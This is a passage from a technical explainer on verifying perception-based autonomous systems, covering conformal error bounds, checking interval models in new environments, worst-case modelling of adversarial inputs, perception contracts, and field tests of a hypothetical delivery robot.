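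For numerical estimates, such as an aircraft's distance from the centre line, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the error bound vary with the state. Conformal prediction uses errors on separate data to find a bound that new errors will stay within with a stated frequency. A single bound for all states must be wide enough for the hard ones, so it is wider than necessary for the easy ones.

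### Errors that the data do not contain

When the confusion matrix contains a zero, analysts usually replace it with an upper confidence bound, but some interval tools don't allow an interval that runs from zero up to that bound. The definition Cleaveland and colleagues use requires every interval either to start above zero or to be exactly zero, so that the same transitions always exist. An analyst who wants to keep an unobserved error in such a model has to give it a tiny positive lower bound.

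A confidence bound cannot account for a kind of object that has no row in the table. If the test set contains only pedestrians, vehicles and empty roads, it provides no information about a fallen tree. The modeller can add a row for "anything else", but then needs to know how often such objects appear and how the classifier labels them. Without data, the cautious choice is to assume that the classifier always gives them the most harmful label. The modeller can then treat their frequency as a parameter and use the formula to find how common they can be before the claim fails.

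### Checking the model in a new place

A model that fits the test site may not fit the place where the machine will work. Peper, Miao and colleagues measure how well such a model fits a new environment in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). They first build an interval model from data collected in the original environment and use PRISM to compute a lower bound on the probability that the machine completes its task safely. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the true error rates there lie inside the original intervals.

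The original test of the delivery robot found 10 misses in 500 images, which gave an interval of 0.86 to 3.90 percent for the miss rate. The analyst starts with a prior that treats all miss rates as equally plausible and updates it with the results from the new site. If the new site also produces 10 misses in 500, there is about a 98 percent probability that the true rate is inside the interval. With 30 misses, the probability falls to about 1 percent, so the original result no longer applies.

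A low score indicates a poor fit, which is not always dangerous. If the classifier misses none of 500 obstacles at the new site, the score is again about 1 percent, because the true rate is probably below the interval. The delivery robot's failure probability rises with the miss rate, so it makes more sense to check only whether the new rate is below the upper bound.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. Their model divides the area into 576 square tiles and contains about 16,000 transitions. From the starting corner, the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 0.69 according to the model. They then ran the agent in the original environment four times and in ten others where they had shifted the position estimates by a constant amount:

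| Environment | Shift | Observed success | Confidence that the model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, four data sets | 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Shifted, ten data sets | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.0000 |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but these were easy cases. The tests excluded shifts between 0 and 2.45, because Peper and colleagues could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model. An operator is more likely to encounter a small shift than one that halves the success rate. The position errors in this test also came from a formula, not from a neural network that processes images.

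The confidence in the table should also be read with care. Peper and colleagues compute a confidence value for each tile and report the median, because a tile with little new data can have a very low value even when the model fits. But up to half of the tiles can fit badly without affecting the median, and those may be the tiles next to the barrier. The confidence that all tiles fit can't be higher than the lowest value for any tile. A safety analyst should therefore look at the tiles where an error is most likely to lead to failure. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating on the states that carry the most probability in the verification.

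Widening the intervals improves the fit but weakens the safety bound. Tile size also affects the bound. In a separate test, reducing the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the bound on success from 3.6 percent to 99.98 percent. The 99.98 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the bounds of 69 to 84 percent that the paper gives elsewhere for tiles of the same size, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

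The method compares error rates tile by tile and ignores the order in which errors occur, so it would give the same result for a new environment with the same rates but longer runs of errors. An analyst has to check ρ separately in the new environment.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

An error rate is an average over inputs that nobody selected because they cause errors. If a classifier fails on one image in a million, random tests will almost never find that image, but an opponent who knows it can use it every time. More test data make the average more precise, but it still isn't an upper bound on the error rate an opponent can cause.

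The modeller can replace the error probability with a choice, as in a Markov decision process, and let an opponent choose the most harmful report. If the opponent could make the delivery robot miss every obstacle, the failure probability would rise from 0.27 percent to 9.7 percent. If the opponent could also cause a false alarm at every clear step, the robot would never arrive and would eventually fail.

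A less drastic model assumes that the opponent controls a share *z* of the encounters with obstacles. The miss rate is then 0.02(1 − *z*) + *z*, and the claim holds only if *z* is at most about 2.2 percent. No test set can be used to estimate *z*, because it depends on the opponent's decisions. There may also be no warning in the data before the first attack.

Perception contracts take the worst-case approach. A contract lists, for each true state, the reports that the perception system may give. Without using error rates, the designer proves that the machine stays safe whichever of those reports it receives. The proof holds only if every report the perception system gives is on the list for the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses such contracts in reverse. Its software estimates which true states could have produced a report and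 acts as if the most dangerous of them were true.

Miao and colleagues tested this correction on simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from other vehicles. In 45 scenarios where the original system was unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33 and made those trips only 2.8 percent longer on average. They attribute the remaining failures to the true state being outside the estimated set. They had learned those sets from data, so an input unlike the data can defeat the correction too. The scenarios varied the weather and the road, so they are weaker evidence of how the correction would perform against an opponent who looks for such inputs.

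### How far parameters and field tests can help

Defenders of the method can reply that these assumptions are at least explicit, so a reviewer can challenge them one by one. Someone who drives a robot around for a month and counts the collisions also assumes that next month will be similar, but need not write this down. Several of the model's assumptions can become parameters, such as the probability of repetition, the share of night trips and the frequency of unknown objects. The analyst doesn't always need a precise estimate of these parameters, because the formula also gives the highest value at which the claim still holds.

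Simulation and field tests can then check the model's predictions. To support the delivery robot's claim at 95 percent confidence by testing the failure probability directly, the operator would need 598 deliveries without a failure. Even if the predicted failure probability of 0.00265 is exactly right, the chance of completing 598 deliveries without a failure is only about one in five.

Common events provide evidence much sooner. The delivery robot's formula is based on about 0.52 sudden stops per delivery, so 200 deliveries should produce about 105. If false alarms are independent, only about 5 of these stops should come immediately before another one. If the log shows 30, false alarms are not independent, and the operator has learned this without a collision. Misses are too rare for the same check, since the robot meets only about one obstacle every ten deliveries. The operator can instead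 place obstacles on a closed route and record how the classifier responds to each one over time.

This reply is convincing for assumptions that someone has identified and can test with recorded data. In practice, though, every new parameter needs its own data and makes the formula longer. With all 26 error rates included, the taxiing model was already too large for three decisions, even without light or repetition. Adding them may require parameter lifting instead of a formula.

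The reply is weaker for conditions that nobody has thought of. A field test can reveal such a condition only if it occurs during the test, and the test does not work against an opponent who changes tactics after it ends. For these cases, the operator has to restrict where the robot may go or add a safeguard that does not depend on the classifier, such as a bumper switch that cuts the motors on contact.
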